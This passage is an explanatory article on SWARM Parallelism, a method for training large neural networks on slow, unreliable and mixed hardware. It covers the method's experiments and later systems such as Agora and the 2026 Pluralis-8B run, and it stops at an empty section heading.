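# SWARM Parallelism: training large models on unreliable, mixed hardware

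## Why training needs fast networks, and why wider models need them less

SWARM Parallelism (Stochastically Wired Adaptively Rebalanced Model Parallelism) is a method for training a neural network too large for any single device on machines that differ in speed, have slow connections and may disappear without notice. Max Ryabinin, Tim Dettmers, Michael Diskin and Alexander Borzunov developed it at HSE University in Moscow, the Russian technology company Yandex and the University of Washington. They submitted an anonymous first version of the paper to the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), posted a revised version on the preprint server arXiv in January 2023, and published the final version, *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

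SWARM was designed for cheap hardware. Cloud companies rent out spare machines as preemptible instances, which they can take back at any time. According to the 2022 submission, these cost between a tenth and a half as much as dedicated machines. Research groups and volunteers could also pool computers they already own. The problem with both options is their slow networks. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later system for training over the internet, gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a datacenter server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. A machine on the public internet gets hundreds of megabits per second (Mb/s), roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers, and a message and its reply take tens to hundreds of milliseconds instead of a few microseconds.

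### What crosses the network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable parameters and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every layer outputs a list of numbers for each token, and the length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. Each training step runs a batch of examples forward through the layers and measures the error of the predictions. It then works backward through the layers to compute gradients, which determine how to change each parameter to reduce the error. An optimizer applies the changes before the next step begins.

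The simplest way to spread training over many devices is data parallelism, in which each device holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the batch. To keep the copies from drifting apart, the devices average their gradients at every step through an operation called All-Reduce, which gives every device the same result. The traffic depends on the number of parameters. In an example from Ryabinin and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters produces 2 GB of 16-bit gradients per synchronization. In a ring All-Reduce, a common form, about twice that volume crosses each participant's link, as Avraham and colleagues note, because every piece of the gradient travels round the ring once to be summed and once more to deliver the average. Sending 4 GB takes just over a minute at 500 Mb/s, while a datacenter completes a whole training step in under a second.

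Devices can communicate much less by synchronizing less often or sending less each time. *ResBM* (2026), a paper on training over slow links, credits recent methods with cutting the overhead of data parallelism by up to 500 times. Memory is a harder problem, because every device must hold and run the entire model, and a cheap graphics processing unit (GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic) cannot do that for a model with many billions of parameters.

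Larger models therefore have to be split across devices. In tensor parallelism, each device computes a slice of every layer, and all the devices must exchange results after each layer, so engineers usually confine it to a single server. The 2022 submission estimates that at 500 Mb/s it becomes feasible only for layers more than 65,536 units wide, over five times the width of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

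Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers and gives each device a stage, which is a group of consecutive layers. In the forward pass, each stage receives activations from the previous stage, computes, and sends its own activations to the next. In the backward pass, each stage sends back the gradients that the previous stage needs to compute its own. To keep all the stages busy at once, the pipeline splits each batch into microbatches, small groups of examples that pass through the stages one after another. Some devices still sit idle at the start and end of each batch, when the pipeline is only partly full. But devices only have to send the activations at stage boundaries and their gradients, and each device only has to hold its own stage.

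However, a rigid pipeline is poorly suited to unreliable machines. It runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so one weak GPU slows all the others. If a device disappears, the only copy of its layers may be lost, and the remaining devices can't run the forward or backward pass. Even well-kept clusters lose machines regularly. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days during the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours. An operator who owns the cluster can restart from a saved copy each time, but if machines leave every few minutes, restarting would take up most of the run. SWARM instead assigns several machines to each stage and chooses among them for every microbatch, though this rerouting would help little if the links between stages were too slow.

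### The square-cube law

The paper's subtitle describes training large models as "surprisingly communication-efficient" because widening a model increases computation faster than network traffic. In a simplified pipeline, each stage holds an n-by-n matrix (a table of numbers), multiplies it by an n-by-n input matrix and sends the product on. The product has n² entries, each of which takes n multiplications to compute, so the stage performs about n³ operations and sends n² numbers. Doubling n increases the computation eightfold but the traffic only fourfold. Ryabinin and colleagues named this the square-cube law, after the physical principle, dating back to Galileo, that a body's volume grows faster than its surface area.

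Some algorithms multiply matrices in fewer than n³ operations, and the 2022 submission asserted that computation would outgrow traffic whichever algorithm was used. No one had proved this at the time, and many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, the same as for traffic. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with that value formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. An exponent above 2 makes the assertion true for the simplified pipeline, though practical training uses the n³ method anyway.

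The simplified pipeline only loosely matches real language models. Nearly all of them are Transformers, in which the number of tokens in a batch does not have to grow with the width d. If that number is fixed, computation grows with d² instead of d³, and traffic grows with d instead of d², because each token is sent as a list of d numbers. *ResBM* gives the rates as n³ and n² in the hidden dimension, which is right only if the number of tokens grows along with the width, but the ratio of computation to traffic is proportional to width either way. Transformers also compare every token with every other, an operation called attention, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length but only linearly with width. For wide models and short texts, attention is a small part of the total computation.

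Tripling the width of a Transformer layer triples the data a stage sends but increases the computation ninefold. For example, with 512 tokens, 16-bit activations and a 500 Mb/s link, a stage of width 4,096 sends 512 × 4,096 × 16 bits, or about 34 megabits, in 67 milliseconds (ms). At width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, it sends about 101 megabits in 201 ms. A layer of width d has roughly 12d² parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token across the forward and backward passes. For 512 tokens, that gives 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations (FLOP) for the narrower layer and 5.6 × 10¹² for the wider one.

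Suppose a GPU sustains 10¹³ operations per second, a round number chosen for illustration. It computes the narrower layer in 62 ms, but a stage in the middle of the pipeline needs 134 ms to send its activations forward and an equal volume of gradients back. Even if sending and computing overlap perfectly, the GPU is idle more than half the time. The wider layer takes about 560 ms to compute and 400 ms to send, so the transfer can finish while the GPU is still computing. These times are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

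A GPU ten times as fast would finish the wider layer in 56 ms and then wait for the network, just as with the narrower layer. This is why Avraham and colleagues state the law for a fixed accelerator speed. Placing two layers on a device instead of one also helps, because it doubles the computation without changing the traffic at the boundary. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe and colleagues did this with a 16-layer model and found that the gap to centralized training narrowed. They took the result as validation of the square-cube law, but it shows the effect of more computation per boundary and doesn't test the effect of width.

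The square-cube law does not help with averaging gradients among machines that hold the same stage. That traffic is proportional to the number of parameters, which quadruples when the width doubles. With a fixed batch size and number of machines, the computation also quadruples, so widening the model does not change the ratio of averaging traffic to computation.

### Testing the law on V100s

Ryabinin and colleagues checked the arithmetic separately from the rest of SWARM. They used identical servers, each with one V100, an Nvidia datacenter GPU released in 2017, and limited the network to 500 Mb/s in both directions. Each model had 12 Transformer layers, one per server, and processed one sequence of 512 tokens at a time. They tested three layer widths: 768 units, as in the base version of BERT, an early Google language model; 4,096, a size known as "xxlarge"; and 12,288, as in GPT-3, although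 the full GPT-3 has 96 layers. They also added artificial delays to the links. The 2022 submission lists all the delays, along with a fourth configuration that puts several layers in each stage and uses 8-bit activations.

| Added round-trip delay | Base (768) | xxlarge (4,096) | GPT-3-sized (12,288) | 4,096, several layers per stage, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.0% | 32.1% | 82.1% | 89.5% |
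| 10 ms | 11.8% | 28.9% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| 50 ms | 4.9% | 20.1% | 70.3% | 79.5% |
| 100 ms | 2.8% | 14.9% | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| 200 ms | 1.5% | 10.1% | 48.5% | 59.2% |

The percentages are GPU utilization, and they rise with width in every row. A delay of 100 ms is typical between machines on different continents. At that delay, the GPT-3-sized layers lose around a quarter of their utilization and the base layers lose more than four fifths, because the delay per message is fixed and matters less when each message comes with more work. Even the widest layers still leave their GPUs idle 40% of the time. The fourth column is more encouraging for anyone whose model is narrower than GPT-3, since it shows higher utilization at a third of GPT-3's width.

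Utilization here means the share of time a GPU is busy. It can differ greatly from the share of the chip's peak speed that training achieves, because a busy GPU may be working slowly. In the 2022 submission, the base model computed for 66 ms per batch and waited for 298 ms, xxlarge computed for 568 ms and waited for 1,204 ms, and the GPT-3-sized model computed for 5,317 ms and waited for 1,158 ms. Computing time grew 9.4 times from xxlarge to the GPT-3-sized model, close to the ninefold growth the formula predicts. From base to xxlarge it grew only 8.6 times, though the formula predicts about 28. The likely reason is that small matrices do not fill a large chip, so the GPU processed the base layers at about a third of the speed it reached on xxlarge, while still counting as busy. The base model's 18.0% utilization therefore overstates how efficiently it used the GPU compared with the wider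 models.

Waiting time hardly changed between the two wider models even though traffic tripled, presumably because more of the transfer took place during the longer computation, as the law predicts. The experiment was run under favorable conditions, with uniform machines, steady bandwidth and no failures.

### Sending fewer bits

A team that cannot widen its model can instead reduce the data sent between pipeline stages. Halving the number of bits sent raises the ratio of computation to traffic as much as doubling the model's width. Ryabinin and colleagues examined three ways to reduce this data.

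The mildest way to reduce traffic is to send each activation as an 8-bit number instead of a 16-bit one, using 256 unevenly spaced levels that Dettmers proposed in 2015. This halves the traffic with almost no loss in quality and no change to the model. In the 2022 submission, the team added Huffman coding, which gives frequent values shorter codes, and reported a combined saving of 62%.

The other methods alter the architecture. A bottleneck layer multiplies the list of activations by a matrix that shortens it, say from 1,024 numbers to 256, and the receiving stage multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original length. The model learns both matrices during training. The team had to rescale the numbers before and after the shortening, a step called layer normalization, because training otherwise diverged. A maxout layer instead divides the numbers into groups of, for example,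 four and keeps only the largest in each group. The receiving stage then restores the original length with a learned matrix.

For the 2022 submission, the team tried both on a 16-layer, 253-million-parameter model trained on web text. They measured perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Without compression, the model reached a perplexity of 19.7.

| Compression | Bottleneck, 2 stages | Maxout, 2 stages | Bottleneck, 4 stages | Maxout, 4 stages |
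|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 19.5 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| 4x | 21.6 | 20.5 | 28.9 | 21.3 |

Neither method did any harm with one boundary and twofold compression. With four stages, and therefore three boundaries, the bottleneck's score worsened sharply at fourfold compression, from 19.7 to 28.9, while maxout's held at 21.3. Information lost at one boundary affects every later layer, so the losses can accumulate as the pipeline lengthens. *ResBM* also describes activations as fundamentally harder to compress than the parameter gradients of data parallelism.

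In the 2023 paper, models with bottleneck or maxout layers needed 26–28% more training steps than an uncompressed model to reach the same perplexity. Whether compression still shortens training depends on how long the GPUs would otherwise wait. By a rough calculation from the V100 timings, halving the xxlarge model's waiting time would make each step take a third less time, so the run would finish sooner despite the extra steps. The GPT-3-sized model spends only 18% of its time waiting, so even eliminating the wait would not make up for the extra steps. These layers are therefore least useful for the widest models, at least on links without added delay.

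For their large training run on 400 cheap cloud GPUs, Ryabinin and colleagues used 8-bit compression but not the methods that change the model's architecture. Later systems use purpose-built methods to compress activations about a hundredfold.

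## How SWARM works and what its 2023 experiments showed

SWARM assigns each stage of the model to a group of machines, called peers, that hold identical parameters. Each microbatch takes its own path through the model, visiting one peer per stage, instead of following a fixed pipeline. This design is meant to cope with machines that differ in speed and may leave at any moment.

### The path of one microbatch

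A process called a trainer directs each microbatch. Trainers hold no model parameters and use no GPU, so one machine can run several. In the 2022 submission, every device runs its own trainer. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on detecting dishonest peers, instead assigns the trainers to the run's coordinator, who can run them on Amazon's cloud for about 15 cents an hour each, compared with $1.21 an hour for a machine with a GPU.

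To find the peers currently serving stage 1, the trainer first checks a distributed hash table, a directory split among the participating machines. Any machine can work out from an entry's name where it is stored, so the directory needs no central server. Peers announce themselves in the directory every few minutes.

The trainer keeps a running total of each peer's processing time and sends the next microbatch to the peer with the smallest total. Suppose peer A takes 1 second per microbatch, peer B takes 2, both totals start at zero, and ties go to A. The first microbatch goes to A, raising its total to 1, and the second goes to B, raising its total to 2. The next four go to A, A, B and A. A has then processed four microbatches and B two, and each has worked for 4 seconds. If ties went to B instead, the order would change, but A would still process four of the six.

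The trainer estimates these times from how long each peer takes to respond. Response time includes network delay, so nearby peers appear faster, and a trainer sends more of its work to peers in its own cloud region. Ryabinin and colleagues call the scheme stochastic wiring, although most of the randomness is in the order in which a trainer first goes through the list of peers.

If a peer fails to respond, the trainer bans it until it announces itself again, and sends the microbatch to another peer in the same stage. If the peer responds, the trainer chooses a peer in stage 2 in the same way and sends it the activations. After the last stage, gradients travel back along the same path. To save memory, peers discard many activations from the forward pass and recompute them when the gradients arrive. Each peer also keeps a queue of waiting microbatches, so a delayed message does not immediately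 leave its GPU idle.

### One update per batch

Peers add up their gradients over many microbatches without changing any parameters. Once the whole system has processed a set number of examples, the peers of each stage average their gradients by All-Reduce and apply the same update. A fast peer contributes more examples than a slow one, but both end up with the same parameters. A peer that misses the update has to reload the current state from its neighbors before continuing.

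In ordinary synchronous training, too, every device finishes its share of the batch before any parameter changes. The average gradient doesn't depend on which machine processed which example, so SWARM needs the same number of steps as conventional training, as long as an option called delayed parameter updates is off. With that option on, peers start the next batch while the optimizer is still applying the last update, so they compute some gradients from slightly outdated parameters. The equivalence with conventional training covers only the routing and the updates, because 8-bit compression slightly alters the numbers.

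Because updates are synchronous, some machines wait at the end of every batch. *Exploring Asynchronism in SWARM Parallelism* (Zuo et al., 2025) later modified the method to avoid this.

### When peers come and go

A new peer joins the stage with the longest queues and downloads that stage's parameters and optimizer statistics from the peers already there. Because all peers in a stage hold the same state, training can continue as long as every stage has one working peer and at least one trainer is running. If the last peer in a stage leaves, the current parameters of that stage's layers are lost unless someone has saved a copy elsewhere.

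Departures can also unbalance the pipeline over time. If one stage loses more peers than the others, it slows the whole pipeline and leaves machines in other stages partly idle. SWARM corrects this with adaptive rebalancing. At fixed intervals, the peers compare the queues of all the stages, and a peer from the least loaded stage moves to the most loaded one and downloads that stage's state, as a new peer would.

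To measure the benefit, Ryabinin and colleagues ran a simulation with four stages, replaying a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving their large training run. They chose the stage of each departing machine at random and averaged ten repetitions. In the table, 100% is the throughput of a strategy that always has the best possible arrangement.

| Rebalancing | Whole 32 hours | First hour | Last hour |
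|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 99.0% | 45.4% |
| Every 300 seconds | 95.8% | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| Every 60 seconds | 97.6% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

The last column matters most for a long run. Without rebalancing, the imbalance grew until the pipeline ran at less than half its possible speed, so the 82.7% average would probably have been lower over a longer period. Rebalancing every minute helped only slightly more than every five minutes and required more traffic through the directory. In further simulations with up to 32 stages, throughput fell as the number of stages rose, because an unlucky run of departures was more likely to hit at least one of them. Rebalancing recovered part of the loss.

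Anyone who wants to repeat this with the original software may have to write some of it themselves, because the notes accompanying the public code for *SWARM Parallelism* list rebalancing between stages among the features not yet added.

The 2023 experiments did not vary the crash rate in a live system, but a rival team, Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, later did in *Go With The Flow* (2025). They argue that SWARM handles crashes well only in the forward pass. If a peer disappears during the backward pass, they write, SWARM has to rerun the microbatch through the entire pipeline. They also object that SWARM ignores differences in memory and routes greedily, picking each next peer without considering the rest of the path.

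Blagoev and colleagues compared SWARM with a router they designed to minimize delay over whole paths. Their tests used five GPUs, each standing in for several machines, with simulated links of 50 to 500 Mb/s. When the machines had unequal capacity but never crashed, SWARM needed 1.59 minutes per microbatch. When they had a 10% chance of leaving or rejoining in each iteration, SWARM needed 4.53 minutes and the new router 2.45. SWARM's results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 4.08 minutes. On identical machines that never crashed, SWARM was about level with the new router for one model (0.53 minutes against 0.58) and clearly slower for another (0.68 against 0.37). The comparison was run by the competing system's designers on a small emulated network, but it suggests that a system can survive crashes and still lose a lot of time recovering from them.

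### Speed on reliable machines

Ryabinin and colleagues compared SWARM with two established systems, GPipe and ZeRO-Offload, on 16 identical V100s with 500 Mb/s links and no failures, conditions that favor the other two. GPipe is a conventional pipeline in which each device has a fixed place. ZeRO-Offload is a form of data parallelism in which every GPU runs the whole model and keeps the optimizer's data, and if necessary the parameters, in the computer's main memory.

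The team measured how long each system took to process 6,250 sequences of 512 tokens, the largest batch used for GPT-3. They then repeated the test with an added delay of 100 ms, varying by up to 50 ms either way. The first two sets of rows in the table are for four-layer models, and the third is for the team's own architecture, which has 48 layers of width 4,096.

| Layers | System | Minutes per batch, no delay | Minutes per batch, with delay | Minutes to average gradients, with delay |
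|---|---|---|---|---|
| xxlarge (4,096) | SWARM | 44.2 | 48.2 | 0.9 |
| | GPipe | 40.1 | 108.8 | 1.1 |
| | ZeRO-Offload | 33.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3-sized (12,288) | SWARM | 168.3 | 186.7 | 7.6 |
| | GPipe | 164.5 | 218.4 | 7.8 |
| | ZeRO-Offload | 272.7 | 272.7 | 27.3 |
| Authors' architecture | SWARM | 432.2 | 452.9 | 1.0 |
| | GPipe | 420.0 | 602.1 | 1.1 |
| | ZeRO-Offload | 372.0 | 372.0 | 4.8 |

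Without added delay, GPipe was slightly faster than SWARM on all three models. With the delay, GPipe's time on the xxlarge layers almost tripled, while SWARM's rose by 9%. The team attributes SWARM's advantage to its queues, which give a GPU other microbatches to work on while messages are in transit. SWARM is therefore the better pipeline for machines that are far apart, even if they are all reliable.

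The delay did not affect offloading's processing time, because its devices exchange nothing until the batch is complete. Offloading was faster than SWARM on the xxlarge layers and on the architecture that the team designed and later trained at scale. SWARM was faster only on the GPT-3-sized layers, where offloading took 46% longer even with the delay. At that size, offloading also needed 190 GB of main memory per machine at its peak, and the team had to double the test machines' memory to run it.

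Averaging gradients takes longer with offloading because every device has to average the whole model instead of one stage. Averaging happens once per batch, so it takes up a larger share of the time when batches are small. By a rough calculation from the times with delay, SWARM would be faster than offloading on the xxlarge layers with batches of fewer than about 1,400 sequences, and on the paper's architecture with fewer than about 300. Batches for large language models are usually bigger than that, so the stronger argument for SWARM at these widths is that it can run on machines with little memory.

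### The 400-GPU run

In the main experiment, the team trained a language model on 400 preemptible cloud machines, each with one T4, a low-power Nvidia GPU. The training data came from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text. As a baseline, they trained the same model on 128 A100s, much faster datacenter GPUs, using data parallelism with offloading. Both runs lasted about four weeks, and their loss curves, which track prediction error during training, were similar.

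The abstract of *SWARM Parallelism* describes the model as having "1B shared parameters (≈13B before sharing)". The model has three stages of 16 layers each, and all the layers in a stage use the same parameters. A microbatch still passes through 48 layers, so the model requires as much computation as a much larger one. But peers only average the gradients of one layer per stage, which cuts gradient traffic by a factor of 16, and a new peer has much less to download. Sharing parameters doesn't change the size of the activations that pass between stages.

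The figure of 13 billion is approximate. The paper bases it on the model's computing cost, which it describes as comparable to that of the 13-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 family. A model with 48 separate layers of width 4,096 would have about 9.7 billion parameters, using the usual estimate of 12d² per layer. The trained model has only about 1 billion distinct parameters, and matching a larger model's computing cost does not make it equally capable.

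The loss curves are good evidence that routing microbatches through changing sets of machines does not disrupt learning, but weaker evidence about anything else. The 2022 submission plots loss against tokens processed to set aside the difference in hardware speed, so similar curves do not mean that the T4s trained as fast as the A100s. The plot ends at about 20 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. The team did not report how the finished model performed on any language task.

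The researchers measured speed separately, using randomly generated data. The table below gives all speeds in samples per second. Its best case is an estimate for a network with unlimited bandwidth and no delay, which they obtained by running one stage on a single server and scaling up the result.

| GPUs | With sharing: measured | With sharing: best case | Without sharing: measured | Without sharing: best case |
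|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 T4s | 17.6 | 19.2 | 8.8 | 19.3 |
| 56 A100s | 16.9 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 25.1 |
| Both together | 27.3 | – | 13.4 | – |

With layer sharing, the T4s reached 92% of their best-case speed. Without it, they reached 46% and the A100s only 32%. The computation is the same in both cases, so the likely cause is the extra gradient traffic, which the square-cube law does not reduce. Nearly all current language models have separate parameters for each layer, so the results without sharing are the relevant ones for them. The paper nonetheless concludes that its approach achieves high performance regardless of architecture details, which is hard to reconcile with a pipeline running at less than half its best-case speed.

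The results for the mixed fleet are more favorable to SWARM. Together, the T4s and A100s processed 27.3 samples per second, about 79% of the sum of their separate speeds. The percentage was almost the same without sharing. A rigid pipeline would have limited the A100s to the speed of the T4s.

Some details of the run remain unclear. The 2022 submission gives the same throughput figures for the version with sharing, but describes a model with four stages of 12 layers, not three of 16. In its scaling test, throughput rose roughly in line with the number of T4s, from 8 to 128. The test stopped at 128 because the researchers could not reliably keep more preemptible machines than that for a long time. The number working at any moment during the four-week run was therefore probably often below 400.

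### How much bandwidth it needs

SWARM Parallelism claims in its abstract that the model was trained with "less than 200Mb/s network". The 2022 version gave 400 Mb/s in the same sentence. Yet both versions report the same measurements of the bandwidth needed to keep the GPUs fully busy. T4s need 318 Mb/s of upload and 398 Mb/s of download, and A100s need 436 and 545 Mb/s. These figures come from machines in the middle of the pipeline and include the savings from 8-bit compression. Averaging gradients, loading state, maintaining the directory and streaming the training data add roughly another 100 Mb/s.

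Both claims could be true if the machines trained on slower links and were sometimes idle, since the higher figures are the speeds needed for full utilization. But the main text has no throughput measurement at 200 Mb/s, so it doesn't directly support the abstract's claim of high throughput at that speed. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download, so a volunteer with a T4 could find the upload requirement of over 300 Mb/s harder to meet than the download requirement.

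### What it saved

Ryabinin and colleagues also tested whether cheap machines reduce the total cost of training. They trained a version of ALBERT, a small Google language model that also shares parameters between layers, until it reached a fixed loss. One run used conventional data parallelism on reliable V100s, and two used SWARM on preemptible machines.

| Machines | Hours | Cost per hour | Total cost |
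|---|---|---|---|
| 8 reliable V100s | 175.4 | $7.83 | $1,374 |
| 8 preemptible V100s, SWARM | 192.6 | $5.38 | $1,037 |
| 32 preemptible T4s, SWARM | 140.8 | $3.54 | $498 |

On the same type of GPU, SWARM took 10% longer but cost 25% less. The T4s finished soonest and cost 64% less than the reliable V100s. Most of the saving comes from lower rental prices, though. ALBERT also fits on a single GPU, so data parallelism that tolerates machines dropping out could have used the same cheap hardware, but the team did not include it in the comparison. The test shows that preemptible machines can be worth using despite interruptions, but it does not isolate what SWARM adds.

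ALBERT is also far below the recommended size for SWARM. The 2022 submission advises against using SWARM for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, for which data parallelism with the model's state divided among the devices can work well. It also advises against SWARM on uniform, stable clusters, where the method adds complexity without any benefit. For very large clusters where machines fail fairly rarely, it still recommends data parallelism that can adjust to machines leaving. It describes SWARM as useful in supercomputers only when they contain a mixture of devices.

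## Systems built on SWARM, and the Pluralis-8B run of 2026

Three of SWARM's four developers also worked on Petals, which uses a similar design to run finished models instead of training new ones. Each volunteer's machine holds a few consecutive layers of a large language model. A user's computer sends its text through a chain of these machines and switches to another if one drops out. Generating text needs no backward pass or gradient averaging, so Petals avoids much of the traffic that training causes.

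SWARM's peers still had to wait for one another at the end of every batch. In 2025, Zuo et al. at Pluralis Research, a company that develops model training over the internet, removed this wait. In their asynchronous version, each peer updates its own parameters without waiting and only periodically averages them with those of the other peers in its stage. However, a peer may change its parameters between the forward and the backward pass, which makes the gradient it receives slightly out of date. The team compensated with Nesterov momentum, which uses recent updates to estimate where the parameters are heading.

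*SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* (Zuo and Avraham, 2025) reported that the system improved training time by up to 45.9% in tests on Wikipedia text at a batch size of 64. The paper also calls the system roughly twice as fast, which fits if the figure means 45.9% less time. When Zuo and Avraham shortened the warmup, the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, to 500 steps, ordinary SWARM and an uncorrected asynchronous version failed to converge properly, but the corrected version still converged.

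### Compressing activations a hundredfold

Asynchronous updates do not reduce the volume of activations, which still have to cross the network for every microbatch. Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained over the internet in 2026, has a width of 5,120 and processes sequences of 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, the activations for one sequence come to about 671 megabits and take 3.4 seconds to cross a 200 Mb/s link. SWARM's 8-bit compression would reduce that to 0.8 seconds, which is still longer than the 0.28 seconds a typical GPU in the middle of the pipeline took to process a microbatch.

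Ramasinghe and colleagues had already developed a stronger method in their work on subspace networks, which also circulated under the title *Protocol Models*. It relies on how a Transformer builds up its activations. For each token, the model keeps a running total of d numbers, where d is the width, and every layer adds its output to that total. If all the layers can add only combinations of the same k fixed patterns, the sum of their additions is also a combination of those patterns, so k numbers are enough to describe it. Mathematically, the additions stay within a k-dimensional subspace.

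The running total also contains a fixed starting value for each token, F, which both peers know. If X is the full set of activations and the columns of the matrix U are the k patterns, the sender transmits (X − F)U, which has k numbers per token. The receiver multiplies this by the transpose of U and adds F to recover X exactly. Gradients return in the same compressed form. In Pluralis-8B, k is about 51, so the 671 megabits shrink to about 7 and cross the same link in 34 milliseconds.

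The transfer loses no information, but the restriction limits what the layers can compute. Avraham and colleagues estimate that an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters, compared with the 8.6 billion that Pluralis-8B trains. They tested the method on a model with about 1 billion parameters for 10,000 steps. Its loss curve matched that of a centralized run, though they do not say whether the centralized model had the same restriction.

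*ResBM* describes a rival method from the company Macrocosmos, which places a small trainable encoder and decoder at each stage boundary and compresses activations 128-fold. Its developers object that the original subspace method needs a modified optimizer and periodic subspace adjustments. They also found that models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, are harder to compress than those trained with the more common AdamW, which Pluralis-8B used. Pluralis has since reported that Muon-trained models also develop the structure that subspace compression relies on, and has built a variant of Muon to strengthen that structure.

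A subspace network must be restricted from the start of training, so the method does not suit existing models. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, a Pluralis paper from September 2026, describes a way to continue training open models over slow links by masking part of the activations in most updates.

### What Agora kept and what it changed

Avraham and colleagues describe SWARM as the earlier method closest to Agora, the system used to train Pluralis-8B. Agora keeps SWARM's trainers, speed-weighted routing and groups of peers that share a stage. It differs mainly in how peers update and average their parameters.

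| | SWARM (2023) | Agora (Pluralis-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 8-bit | compressed 100-fold |
| Update | all peers in a stage apply the same averaged gradient | each peer applies its own gradient |
| Averaging | all gradients, every step | 5% of the weights, every 20 steps |
| Machines that compute the average | the stage's peers | only those run by Pluralis |
| New peers | download the current state and start | download a saved copy and catch up for 500 steps |
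| Balancing stages | peers move between stages | a server places new peers where they are needed |

Agora averages weights rather than gradients because weights barely change from one step to the next, so peers can average slightly old copies in the background. A gradient is only useful for the step that produced it, so peers would have to exchange it before continuing. Sending all the weights would still take too long. A single Transformer layer of this width has about 310 million parameters, or 10 gigabits, and takes 50 seconds to send at 200 Mb/s. Peers therefore send a different twentieth of the layer in each round, which takes 2.5 seconds. At this rate, they average every parameter once in 400 steps.

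A round of averaging can last as long as five training steps, and the peer keeps training in the meantime. When the round ends, the peer adds the difference between the average and the copy it sent to its current weights. Replacing its weights with the average would erase the progress it made during the round.

Because peers in the same stage no longer hold identical weights, they are not interchangeable in the backward pass. In a test with the 1-billion-parameter model, the team either returned each microbatch to the peers that had processed it in the forward pass or chose peers afresh. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher with peers chosen afresh, which corresponds to a perplexity about 1.5 times as high.

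New contributors also take longer to become useful than in SWARM. For 400 steps they only take in averages, and for another 100 they process real data to warm up their optimizers without influencing the other peers. At about 50 seconds per step, these 500 steps take almost seven hours.

### The run

Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion tokens, but the reported 60,000 steps of 8.4 million tokens each come to about 503 billion. 176 operators contributed 330 machines, with at most about 60 connected at once. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures, including repeated ones by the same machine. A large group of contributors left together around step 40,000, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

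Contributors needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of 200 Mb/s and a network delay of no more than 80 ms. More than half of the machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090, Nvidia's top gaming cards. But the median machine had 504 GB of main memory, far more than a home computer has, so many of the machines were probably rented servers.

Among contributors that met the minimum bandwidth, those with faster connections did no more work. Delay seemed to matter more, since the most distant group processed about 40% fewer microbatches than the nearest. Some of that gap is due to hardware, because the nearby machines more often had L40S datacenter cards, which did more work than any other type of card.

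The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the rated speed of its GPUs, it was 63% as efficient as a centralized cluster of H100s, Nvidia datacenter GPUs, training the similar Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison excludes the 745 trainers, which use ordinary processors. Part of the shortfall was deliberate. Pluralis kept spare capacity in the middle stages so that the run would not slow when machines left, and GPUs there were busy only 42–50% of the time.

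The run's absolute speed was modest, about what 26 H100s would have achieved. Pluralis's dashboard lists the H100 baseline as 6.74 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of rated speed. One H100 is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second, so it would process roughly 6,700 tokens per second.

The final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower. They plot the two loss curves but do not give a figure for the gap. The reference model used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the gap measures the effect of unreliable, mixed hardware and excludes any effect of those two methods.

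The team published no benchmark scores in its report, so it is hard to compare Pluralis-8B with other models of its size. Pluralis also stopped training before the learning rate had finished falling. The schedule covered 154,900 steps, enough for the whole 1.3-trillion-token dataset, but the run ended at 60,000, when the rate was still about 63% of its peak. Loss usually drops further as the learning rate falls, so completing the schedule would probably have given a lower loss.

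### Who did the work

Avraham and colleagues do not give the contributors' overall share of the computation, but their figures allow an estimate. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which hold 12 of the model's 32 layers. Each of the five middle stages had 4 Pluralis machines and about 12 from contributors. If all the machines in a stage were equally fast, contributors did three quarters of the work on 20 layers, or about 47% of the total. The true share is probably lower, because Pluralis's machines had datacenter connections and contributors could join only after the first 5,000 steps.

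Pluralis also controlled most of the infrastructure that coordinated the run. Its machines computed all the averages, because a contributor that left halfway through would have spoiled the round for everyone in its stage. Its admission server checked each machine, assigned it to a stage and issued the credentials that peers used to recognize one another. Contributors downloaded their starting weights from copies that Pluralis saved in cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

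They also write that no single party ever has the full weights. This was true of the contributors, who each held one middle stage, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and could have assembled the whole model.

### How much unreliability it tolerates

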